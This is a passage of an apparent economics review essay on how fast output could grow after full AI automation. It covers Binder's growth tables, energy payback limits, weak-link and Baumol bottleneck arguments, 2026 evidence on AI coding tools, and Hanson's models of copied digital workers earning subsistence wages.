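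If the economy gave up fossil fuels, it could grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Output would double in about 17 or 18 months, not counting construction delays. These figures assume the equipment costs projected for 2030 and factories running day and night. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

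Binder's main table allows too little for the switch to clean power. It accounts for both that switch and poorer ores by doubling the equipment that mines and wells need, which lowers growth in the emergency case from 0.79 to 0.70. His own solar calculation lowers it to 0.45. The table's doubling time of 14 months is therefore too short for an economy that runs on solar power. Binder says in his later article that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

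### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy provides many services such as haircuts and makes very few machine tools, so it couldn't grow that fast at first even if robots could do every job tomorrow.

Binder starts with a simple model of the transition. Investors put a fixed share s of today's output Y into a separate, fully automated sector each year. This sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g. After t years its capital is

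K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a unit of yearly output takes k units of capital, this happens after

t = (1 / g) × ln(1 + gk / s)

If g is 0.6 and k is 3, investing 13% of output, the current US rate for physical capital, gives a first doubling after four and a half years. Investing only 0.1% gives a first doubling after twelve and a half years. Each tenfold cut in investment delays the first doubling by less than four years, because the automated sector soon grows mostly from its own output. A country therefore couldn't postpone the boom for long just by being slow to invest, as long as somebody invested a little and the automated sector reinvested everything.

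A more detailed model follows 71 groups of industries, each limited by its equipment and by what it can buy from the others. Binder keeps household consumption at its present level, so that nobody gets poorer, and looks for the fastest possible growth.

The planner's final aim makes little difference to this path. Someone who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build up machinery, metals and construction until the economy is growing at its maximum rate, and switch to shoes only near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a detour to a fast road saves time on a long journey.

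The machine-and-steel economy shows how long the detour can take. Suppose it starts with 50 machines in the workshops and 50 in the steelworks, and workshop machines can't make steel. The best plan is to send every new machine to the steelworks until the steelworks have four times as many machines as the workshops. Growth starts at 15% a year and takes almost three years to reach 30%.

In Binder's US model, energy is the slowest essential industry to expand because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each level. These figures include the cost of robots and computers but not construction delays.

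| Energy output | Current use of plant | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays would lengthen the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 4 years, even with factories running day and night. If the economy also reinvested only half its output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Scrapping houses and shops for parts would save a few months at most, partly because people still need most of those buildings.

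Doubling in four years means growing about 17% a year. That is far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but below the usual threshold for explosive growth. On this evidence, the first few years after full automation would look like an extreme investment boom. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and the wages of construction workers, and thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

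The model could overestimate or underestimate the speed of the transition. It assumes that robots can do every job on the first day and that builders already know how to use them, which makes the transition too quick. But it also starts from the US economy of 2017, which could make the transition too slow. By the time such robots exist, companies may have spent years building chip factories and power stations, so the economy would start closer to the mix it needs.

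### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note, describes a longer transition that begins before robots can do everything. In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Robot factories that need no people come second, and nanotechnology comes third.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. It attributes a doubling to more productive workers, a tripling to better-run organizations and another doubling to more people doing manual work.

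The tripling is hard to reconcile with the data Binder uses. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of this gap to factors AI could improve, such as management and research, so raising every plant to the 90th-percentile standard in those areas would add little more than 10% to output. AI might manage factories better than anyone does now, but tripling output this way would require much more than spreading today's best practice.

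Ten times the output would also need far more energy and materials. Binder finds that energy production can't double in the first two years even when robots do all the work. Growth in the first stage would have to come mainly from running existing plants harder, and his figures for emergency production suggest that this would raise output far less than tenfold. A tenfold increase in a few years therefore looks too optimistic for physical output as a whole, though some products could grow that much.

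Both approaches give an initial doubling time of about a year for the second stage. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to speed up as technology improves, but more slowly than AI itself. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. Building a robot also takes longer than training or copying software. A sudden jump in the ability of digital workers would therefore raise physical output only after a delay.

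### Faster methods without new technology

The 2017 tables describe factories built for people. Binder next asks how quickly the economy could reproduce itself if digital workers reorganized production but invented nothing. His central estimate is that it would double every four to eight months, a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year.

Some of the gain is easy to believe. Automated companies don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Removing these and building as fast as the best projects do now would allow growth of about 0.88 a year in the emergency case.

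Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years is a good purchase when the economy grows by 3% a year. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out, and for almost all of its working life the machine's output will be negligible next to that of newer machines. It would be better to build more machines that last only a few years. Nobody knows how far this could go. Binder's more aggressive scenario uses the AI model Claude's estimates of how much each kind of equipment could be cut down, which are not based on measurements.

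The largest gain comes from returning to older production methods that use less machinery. Since 1947, US industry has replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed per unit of output. When robots make labour cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and much more machinery. Binder's model includes production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and uses whichever allow the fastest growth. Combined with the other changes, this allows growth of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. But only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the decades, and for many of those the comparison relies on rough price adjustments.

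Construction delays become a bigger obstacle as growth speeds up. In the machine-and-steel economy, making every machine ten times as productive would raise growth from 30% to 390% a year if new machines could start work at once. If each machine took a year to install, the same improvement would raise growth only from about 22% to 116%. An economy therefore needs short construction times as well as low construction costs to double every few months.

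Clean energy would slow this economy even more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy without offices and other human overheads can grow at a rate of 1.15 a year with today's energy sources, doubling in about 7 months. With ordinary solar farms, the rate is 0.48, and doubling takes about 17 months. Doubling in four to eight months therefore requires either burning fossil fuels on a huge scale or using a much lighter kind of solar power.

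### The physical upper limit

Binder also estimates how fast energy production could grow with decades of engineering progress. The limit comes from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, solar power could then grow by no more than 10% a day, doubling about every week.

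Large solar farms now take about a year to repay the energy used to build them, mostly because they have to last for decades. Binder sketches a solar panel that lasts only one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, which robots would unroll over the ground and fix with steel staples. With iron-air batteries and power lines 1,000 kilometers long, the system would repay its energy in about ten days.

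The factories that make the panels, batteries and cables also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy they are always young, so they have had little time to spread this cost over their products. With g as the growth rate per day, Binder's numbers give

10.4 × g + 154 × g² = 1

The first term is the energy that goes directly into the power system, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across all his designs, with up to twelve days of transport at every step, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

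This is an upper limit, not a forecast. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Its batteries also need a catalyst that works for a year, and researchers have so far shown only that it lasts for hundreds of hours. Even so, the result suggests that energy alone doesn't rule out Hanson's doubling time of one month.

But energy output couldn't keep doubling every month for long. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. That is between eight and nine doublings, so an economy whose energy use doubled every month would run out of land in less than nine months. Existing reserves of iodine and cesium would run out sooner, after two or three doublings, though seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs might not need cesium. Once the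 land ran out, the economy could keep doubling its output only by using less energy per unit, finding other energy sources or moving into space.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that even ten days is too slow, because plants such as duckweed double in a day or two and solar panels could in principle repay their energy that quickly. Binder replies that the fastest algae double in a couple of hours but can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or send energy over long distances. He accepts that nanotechnology might double energy production in several days if it could do everything locally. If it had to store power overnight and move it across a country, it would have the same overhead as his solar design.

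### Chips, and whether any of this is likely

Energy is the tightest limit in Binder's calculations, but he thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be tighter limits. They need long supply chains and very precise manufacturing, and there is no simple way to estimate from physics how quickly either can expand.

One reader of Binder's first post thought that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck, because doubling it every year with current technology would be difficult. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that if chip factories take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

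His data make that quite possible. He has purchases for 398 industries but equipment figures for only about 70 broader groups, so he gives each industry its group's average. Chip factories therefore appear to need about as much equipment per dollar of output as other electronics plants, though they are probably among the most expensive to equip. The tables also treat every dollar of chips alike, so they can't show a shortage of a machine that only one company knows how to make.

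Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a lack of skilled people will limit how fast chip factories can expand over the next decade. They think a large expansion is still plausible, but unlikely to take the world's cumulative computing capacity beyond 10^36 operations by 2034. Digital workers who could do every job would remove this limit, so the finding doesn't contradict Binder's growth rates, but it suggests that the transition could start with too few chips to run the digital workers it needs.

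A more general objection is that how fast an economy could grow is a poor guide to how fast it will grow. Vasco Grilo shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". He is right about the tables, which can't show whether machines will learn to do every job, whether governments will allow the factories or whether owners will keep reinvesting.

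Binder partly accepts this. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. He answers the other two points by citing competition between countries and companies. He also thinks people freed from other work could do the few tasks that resist automation.

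## The view that bottlenecks would keep growth slow

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can do every job. The main economic argument for slow growth is that machines will fail at some jobs for decades, and that those jobs will hold back everything that depends on them.

In his lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) gives radiologists as an example. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them. Ten years later, both their number and their pay have risen, because they do much more than read scans.

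Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." They also use the term "O-ring theory," after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part limits any complicated process. A car may have many parts that could withstand 300 miles an hour, but it can go only as fast as its weakest part allows.

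### What free tasks are worth

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one task can't make up for any shortfall in another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited cooks and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can handle. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited amount of any one task is enough for unlimited output.

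Suppose that production consists of many equally important tasks, and that each starts with an output of 1. For σ between 0 and 1, total output is

Y = (average of y^(−r))^(−1/r), with r = (1 − σ) / σ

where y is the output of a single task. At σ = 0.5, r is 1, so we take the reciprocal of each task's output, average these, and take the reciprocal of the average.

If an economy has 20 tasks with one worker each, and machines suddenly make the output of 19 of them unlimited, the reciprocals of those 19 outputs fall to zero. The last worker still produces 1. The average of the 20 reciprocals is then 1/20, so total output, which is 1 divided by that average, rises from 1 to 20. If the 19 displaced workers now join the last one, that task's output rises to 20 and its reciprocal falls to 1/20. The average is then 1/400, and total output is 400.

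The general case works the same way. If a share s of tasks becomes free, those tasks add nothing to the average. The remaining share, 1 − s, produces y per task, so

Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × y

If workers stay where they are, y is still 1, and output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If the freed workers spread out over the remaining tasks, each task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, which raises the factor to (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

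With 95% of tasks free, output is this many times its original level:

| σ | Workers stay put | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

The case for slow growth is strongest when σ is low and workers cannot move to the tasks that remain. In that case, if σ is near zero, making 19 out of 20 tasks free adds almost nothing to output. Workers might be unable to move because the last task takes ten years to learn, or because the bottleneck is something other than labour, such as land or a building permit. Even in the most favorable case in the table, the gain is finite. After that gain, output can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining work, unless machines take over that work too.

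Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour and on trends in computer spending. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them as they got cheaper. But the share of US business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously.

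If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is low, even very large advances would raise output only modestly. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive labour, meaning everything that somebody could do remotely on a computer. They assume that people doing this work earn a third of GDP, and find that making it free would raise output by only about 19%.

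The 19% figure leaves out the work the former office workers could do instead. Suppose they make up half the workforce, take manual jobs and do them as well as the people already there. Twice as many people would then be doing manual work with the same machines, and the gain would be about 48%. Spread over twenty years, that would still add only about two percentage points a year to growth. So if AI could do all remote work and no physical work, the weak-link argument would rule out explosive growth fairly convincingly.

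### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Those calculations take the set of free tasks as given. Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which that set grows. Firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The economy spends part of its output on research, which makes machines better, so firms use them for more tasks. Output then rises, which pays for more research.

To measure the pace of automation so far, researchers asked ChatGPT's research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. At that pace, it would take almost eighty years for the human share to fall from 19% to 5%.

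If this pattern continues, growth accelerates, but very slowly. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti project output only 4% above its steady-growth path in 2040, equal to two or three years of ordinary growth, and 19% above it in 2060. A March revision, which uses a σ of 0.3 instead of 0.5, lowers these figures to 3% and 13%.

For the first 75 years, this forecast is almost the same whether or not machines eventually take over the last few tasks. After that, growth explodes if machines do take them over, but if 3% of tasks stay human for good, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

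The estimates of past automation are a weak point, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in their January paper. They use ChatGPT's figures for the pace of automation to calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true pace was only half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

In a second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In Jones's slides, which use slightly different numbers, growth reaches 13%. The March paper uses a σ of 0.3 in both scenarios, so its slow forecast depends on both weak links and the assumption that machines will keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical pace. The fast scenario starts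 too high, with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend.

Dominic Coey (2026) writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing about the model is particularly "AI", because a growth economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago. He thinks it is a reasonable way to measure past automation but unlikely to change the mind of anyone who expects rapid growth, and he suggests several changes.

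The model could be changed to let research concentrate on the bottlenecks. It now assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. As Jones notes in his slides, weak links earn high returns. Still, child care and health care have been getting more expensive for decades despite the incentive to make them cheaper.

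Coey also doubts that research will work as it did in the past. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results, and AI research could improve AI itself, which the model can't represent because it treats all ideas alike. Jones and Tonetti tested something similar in January and found that a single 25% increase in research productivity raised the gain after twenty years from 4% to 22%. Such a large effect from a small change makes the 4% look fragile as a forecast, even to someone who accepts the rest of the model.

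Then there is what Coey calls digital labour. He would add a third kind of worker to each task:

task output = a × machines + b × people + c × digital workers

where a, b and c are how much each produces, and investors can add digital workers as they add machines. Mathematically, this is less of a change than it seems, because a digital worker is just a machine that happens to be good at the tasks other machines can't do. The important difference is in timing. Between 1950 and 2023, engineers had to invent a different machine for almost every task, and so machines took tasks over gradually. A digital mind that could learn any job would take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time, and data from before such minds existed can't tell us when that will be.

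Finally, Coey suggests that AI may make people better at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. If so, the 0.5% yearly improvement that Jones and Tonetti assume is too low. They chose that number by introspection, guided by their finding that people have improved slowly in the past.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is more confident than Coey and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that robots as generally capable as a typical worker will arrive around the end of this decade. The first claim is mostly right, although a low elasticity would still make a shortage of energy or chips more damaging. The date is much less certain, because the post infers it largely from AI's rapid progress on computer tasks and assumes that physical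 work will improve along the same curve. Jones's slides point out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to get from completing a desert race in 2005 to where they are now.

### How spending moves to whatever stays slow

Weak links can also come from what people want to buy. When one product becomes very cheap, people usually don't spend all the savings on more of it. If the price of refrigerators halves, a family still buys only one and perhaps spends the savings on a longer holiday. The share of spending on the cheap product falls, and so does its influence on overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

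Suppose people always buy manufactured goods and personal care in equal amounts, and at first spend half their money on each. Factory productivity doubles every year, while carers' productivity never rises. Workers move freely between the two, and prices are proportional to the labour needed.

| Year | Total output | Growth during the year | Share of spending on goods at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
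| Start | 1.00 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3% | 3% |

Factories double their productivity every year, but growth is back to 3% by the fifth year. Output never quite doubles, because nearly all the workers become carers. The faster the factories improve, the sooner this happens.

This is the earlier formula with σ = 0, half the tasks free and workers able to move. The ceiling is therefore much higher if the slow product is a smaller part of the economy. If care began with 5% of spending, output could rise almost twentyfold before growth faded. New products could also delay the slowdown, as could goods that people keep wanting more of, such as better health. There would be no slow product if people were happy with robot carers.

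People would still do some tasks that machines could do. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond gives the example of coffee shops in Washington, DC. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas there still earn about $17 an hour to do it, compared with typical wages of two or three dollars in India. Customers with high incomes can afford to have people serve them, and this pulls up wages in work that has hardly become more productive.

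Binder accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but says this doesn't stop physical production from expanding. He is right if owners keep investing in factories, which they can do even if services like haircuts become very expensive. Baumol's argument is about the total value of what people buy, which can grow slowly while the number of machines doubles every year.

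### Hammond and Caplan on institutions

Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, possibly dramatically, but he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting. In most of his article, a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, he argues against the idea that simply adding more AI workers and researchers can keep output growing that fast.

Hammond compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar. The supply of migrants is practically unlimited, so each extra worker adds very little, which he thinks explains why the country treats them so badly. He expects extra AI researchers to add little too. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, and Hammond thinks the return on extra research will fall toward zero without a major breakthrough.

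The Qatar comparison would be good if the number of workers were all that increased. But digital workers could also build the machines, power stations and factories they need to stay productive, as in the earlier example of a simple economy with one worker per machine. Falling returns to research are a serious problem for forecasts of ever-accelerating growth, but they don't affect Binder's yearly doubling, which assumes no research.

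Hammond also warns against generalizing from one business to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making better pizza don't necessarily help make better hamburgers. This is a good reason not to assume the whole economy will grow like the computer industry. Binder's input-output tables don't have this problem because they cover all industries, including the slow ones.

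Hammond's point about institutions is harder to answer. He thinks building at the speed that explosive growth requires would mean massive violations of property rights and a change of regime, because present institutions couldn't handle it. He doesn't accept China's boom as a precedent because it started from a much lower base, and he compares the difference to a person surviving acceleration from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600.

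Doubling the number of factories, mines and power lines every year would require finding land for them, reaching agreements with the neighbors, and connecting the sites to roads and water, all on twice the scale of the year before. Digital lawyers could write the permit applications in minutes, but residents would still want time to object.

Caplan takes a similar view with less argument. He writes on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, "much less monthly", because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He doesn't say how fast the economy could grow despite any of them, so it is hard to see why they would prevent it from doubling in a year and not just from doubling in, say, three months.

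In a comment on the post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which infrastructure bottleneck no amount of technological progress could double in a year. He thought Caplan must believe that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, is impossible. This is a good challenge to the technological part of Caplan's list. But a planning authority can delay a nanotechnology factory for as long as it can delay a steelworks, so Caplan could think the technology possible and still doubt that anyone would get permission to use it so quickly.

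Binder, like Shulman, answers that only one country has to give permission, because the others would then fall behind. This makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely, but it doesn't show that the countries that give permission will have the ports, power lines and skilled builders to double their output every year. Even growth of 10% or 20% a year could put them far ahead of everyone else.

### One task in twenty

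Binder also replies directly to the weak-link argument. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. He thinks we will probably know how to automate the last task by then.

His twentyfold figure is the entry for σ near 0 in the right-hand column of the first table. It is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that the other tasks can't make up for a shortage of the last one. If σ is 0.3, the same reasoning allows output to rise 72-fold. This formula also gives Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain if people do a tenth of the work and σ is 0.5. They call bottleneck arguments of this kind "relatively weak" because output could grow so much before the bottleneck stopped it.

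But the reply assumes that nearly everybody would move into the remaining work. If the last task is wiring buildings, former accountants and shop assistants have to become electricians, live near the building sites and want the job. Some of them would rather retire on their investments, which a booming economy would make much more valuable. If only a quarter of the workforce became electricians, the ceiling would be fivefold. And if building permits were the bottleneck, the freed workers would help only if the authorities hired them.

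How soon the economy reaches the ceiling also matters. An economy that doubled every year would reach it in a little over four years. Training an electrician usually takes about that long, so workers would have to start changing jobs almost as soon as automation began. Engineers would have the same four years to automate a task they had just failed to automate, though with far more machines and digital researchers than anyone has now. If they failed again, growth would go from explosive to very slow, though the world would still be up to twenty times richer.

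Binder's argument therefore works well for bottlenecks in work that ordinary people can learn, such as care, building and repairs. It is weakest for scarce expertise, where σ may be low and training takes many years.

### Evidence from 2026

Both sides can cite AI's recent record. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of the research group Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. The chips' computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Over the same period, the world economy grew at its usual rate of about 3%.

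People who believe weak links limit growth expect digital workers to affect it much as computers did. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

Someone who expects explosive growth would say agents still do too little of the world's work for their growth to show. If capacity kept growing at this pace, it would be about 450 times larger after four years. If agents could do whole jobs by then, that capacity would amount to a vast new workforce. If they could still do only parts of jobs, most of it would go to tasks that were already cheap and plentiful.

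The share of income that goes to AI would be a better guide to which of these will happen than the growth of capacity, which can't distinguish between them. If AI runs into weak links, its share should eventually shrink as AI gets cheaper, as the share going to computers did after 2000, but if AI can replace most other work, its share should keep rising. Spending on AI is rising now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But some of this spending is a bet on future sales, and the share of income going to computers also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

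Programming gives more detailed evidence because AI has already changed it so much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It measured coding activity by counting commits, the changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

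Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the number of projects rose by 50% but software releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

The weak-link formulas may roughly explain this. Suppose that writing code is half the work of releasing software and becomes free. With σ at 0.25, releases rise by 26% if the effort put into the other steps stays the same, and by about 150% if programmers put all the time they save into testing, reviewing and releasing. The actual figure of 30% is much closer to the first case. Coding isn't really free and the one-half is a guess, but developers seem to have mostly used AI to write more code, without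 moving much of their effort to the steps that now limit releases.

This may change. As Quartz (2026) notes, agents that work on their own only became widely available in mid-2025, and some of the extra code may not have reached users yet. The study also covers only public projects and apps, leaving out the software that companies write for themselves. It measures tools that help programmers, so it provides little evidence about digital workers that could test and release software as well as write it.

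The flat app usage reflects a different kind of limit. Digital workers who did every step could release far more apps, but people would have no more time to use them.

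## Output as the upkeep of the digital workers

In his answer to Woolsey on Econlib, Hanson described the em world as a subsistence economy. Ems would mostly make the computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication they need to keep running, much as peasants mostly grew food to stay alive. When another reader wondered why anyone would pay ems, Hanson replied that they cost something whether or not anyone pays them.

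In the Gizmodo interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he pictured a few huge, hot cities packed with computer hardware, with cooling pipes filling about half the volume. He also gave a reason to doubt Woolsey's guess about games and novels. Spectacular virtual worlds would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoys them, so ems could have superb entertainment even if it stayed a small part of output.

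Time off is expensive compared with other luxuries because ems still need hardware while they rest. An em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per working hour as a copy who works for eight hours and then ends. Hanson expects most em workers to be such short-lived copies.

### How copying lowers wages

Workers would be poor even in an economy that doubles every month, and *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) explains why with the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay to copy her. She doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, but she agrees only if the copy would find its life worth living. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy must live on what it can earn as a lawyer, plus the interest on any money it starts with.

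If lawyers earn much more than a copy needs, the copy can start in debt, borrowing the price of its brain and body and repaying the loan from its wages. The lawyer therefore keeps agreeing to new copies, and each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their pay. She stops when another copy would earn too little to want to exist.

Most uploads might refuse to live like this, but a few willing ones are enough, because they can fill every vacancy with copies of themselves. Hanson's argument requires only that there be enough willing uploads that they can't collude to keep wages up. Pay then falls to about the lowest wage any capable upload will accept. In law, for example, many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one person make up a large part of the profession.

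The same thing happens in trades that no upload has learned yet, as long as copies can borrow the money for training. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. The training share is small when there are many copies. Training that costs a million dollars and produces a million workers adds one dollar to the cost of each.

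Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that the price of computing sets the wage, because an AI agent uses computing hardware to do mental work. Wages therefore wouldn't fall to zero just because copying a file costs almost nothing. The same applies to Hanson's ems.

Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and running an em costs $8,000 a year. At first, 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. Then ems arrive, and the least demanding of them accepts $10,000 a year.

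| | Lawyers | Pay per lawyer | Total upkeep of ems | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 | $100,000 | – | – |
| Ems, free copying | 10,000 | $10,000 | $80 million | $20 million |
| Ems, copying limited to 2,000 | 2,000 | $50,000 | $16 million | $84 million |

With free copying, four fifths of what clients pay for legal work goes to hardware, energy and cooling.

### What limits on copying would change

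With only 2,000 lawyers, upkeep takes less than a fifth of the money. A legal limit on copies would keep the number at 2,000, and so would a minimum wage of $50,000, because clients would hire only 2,000 lawyers at that wage. A tax of $40,000 on each copy would also lead to 2,000 lawyers, but the government would collect $80 million of what is left after upkeep.

Hanson suggests that some families of copies might also limit their own numbers by deciding centrally how many to make, much as a software company charges more than the cost of one more copy to recover its development costs. This works only if no rival family is willing to undercut them.

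People can profit by breaking any of these limits. If the legal minimum is $50,000 and a hidden copy costs $8,000 to run, somebody will hide copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that high minimum wages might need draconian enforcement, and that places with such rules would lose business to places without them. He prefers taxes to bans. He thinks a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another country developed them, while total wealth would still grow faster with taxed uploads than with none.

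Legal work can easily move abroad, so a single country would struggle to keep lawyers' pay up. A worldwide limit seems less hopeless than Hanson suggests, because every copy needs hardware and a data center large enough for millions of ems would be hard to hide.

For ems made from people living now, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that some would willingly copy themselves to work at subsistence level. Hanson accepts that few people who would make productive uploads want to do this. But lenders would look for the exceptions, because they are the most likely to repay, and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Developers of trained AI wouldn't have to find such people, since they could try to train a worker to be willing.

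Subsistence in this sense includes more than an em needs to survive. Hanson expects the most successful families to spend money on whatever raises their long-run returns, including training and rest, and to give up only what he calls "frills". A later section covers whether such lives are worth having.

### Poorer minds in a growing economy

Hanson's 2001 growth model has a precise version of this result. Investors can put their money into ordinary computers or into computers that replace workers, and they move it until both earn the same return. A digital worker's wage therefore equals the cost of renting its computer.

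In his example, with output growing by 45% a year and computer prices halving every two years, ten years have these effects:

| | After ten years |
|---|---|
| Total output | 90 times as large |
| Wage per digital mind | 1/32 of its original level |
| Number of digital minds | 2,900 times as large |

Hanson concludes that consumption per mind falls along with the wage. A mind can still rent the same computer on the lower wage, so if it needs nothing else, it can think as much as before. But it can afford only 1/32 as much of anything whose price hasn't fallen, such as land. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts the same for ems. Hardware is their main cost, so subsistence wages fall with the price of computing, and the em population, weighted by speed, grows even faster than the economy.

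However, the model doesn't show that output would be mostly computers. All computers together, including the minds, have an exponent of 0.27, and other capital has 0.5. As long as the interest rate is at least as high as the growth rate, which is normal in such models, new computers take up no more than 27% of output and other capital no more than 50%, leaving at least 23% for consumption. The model also leaves out energy and wear, so it contains no upkeep in the ordinary sense, and it treats new minds as an investment, like new factories. Hanson's answer to Woolsey therefore holds only if digital minds are a much larger part of production than he assumed in 2001.

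### Korinek's competition between humans and machines

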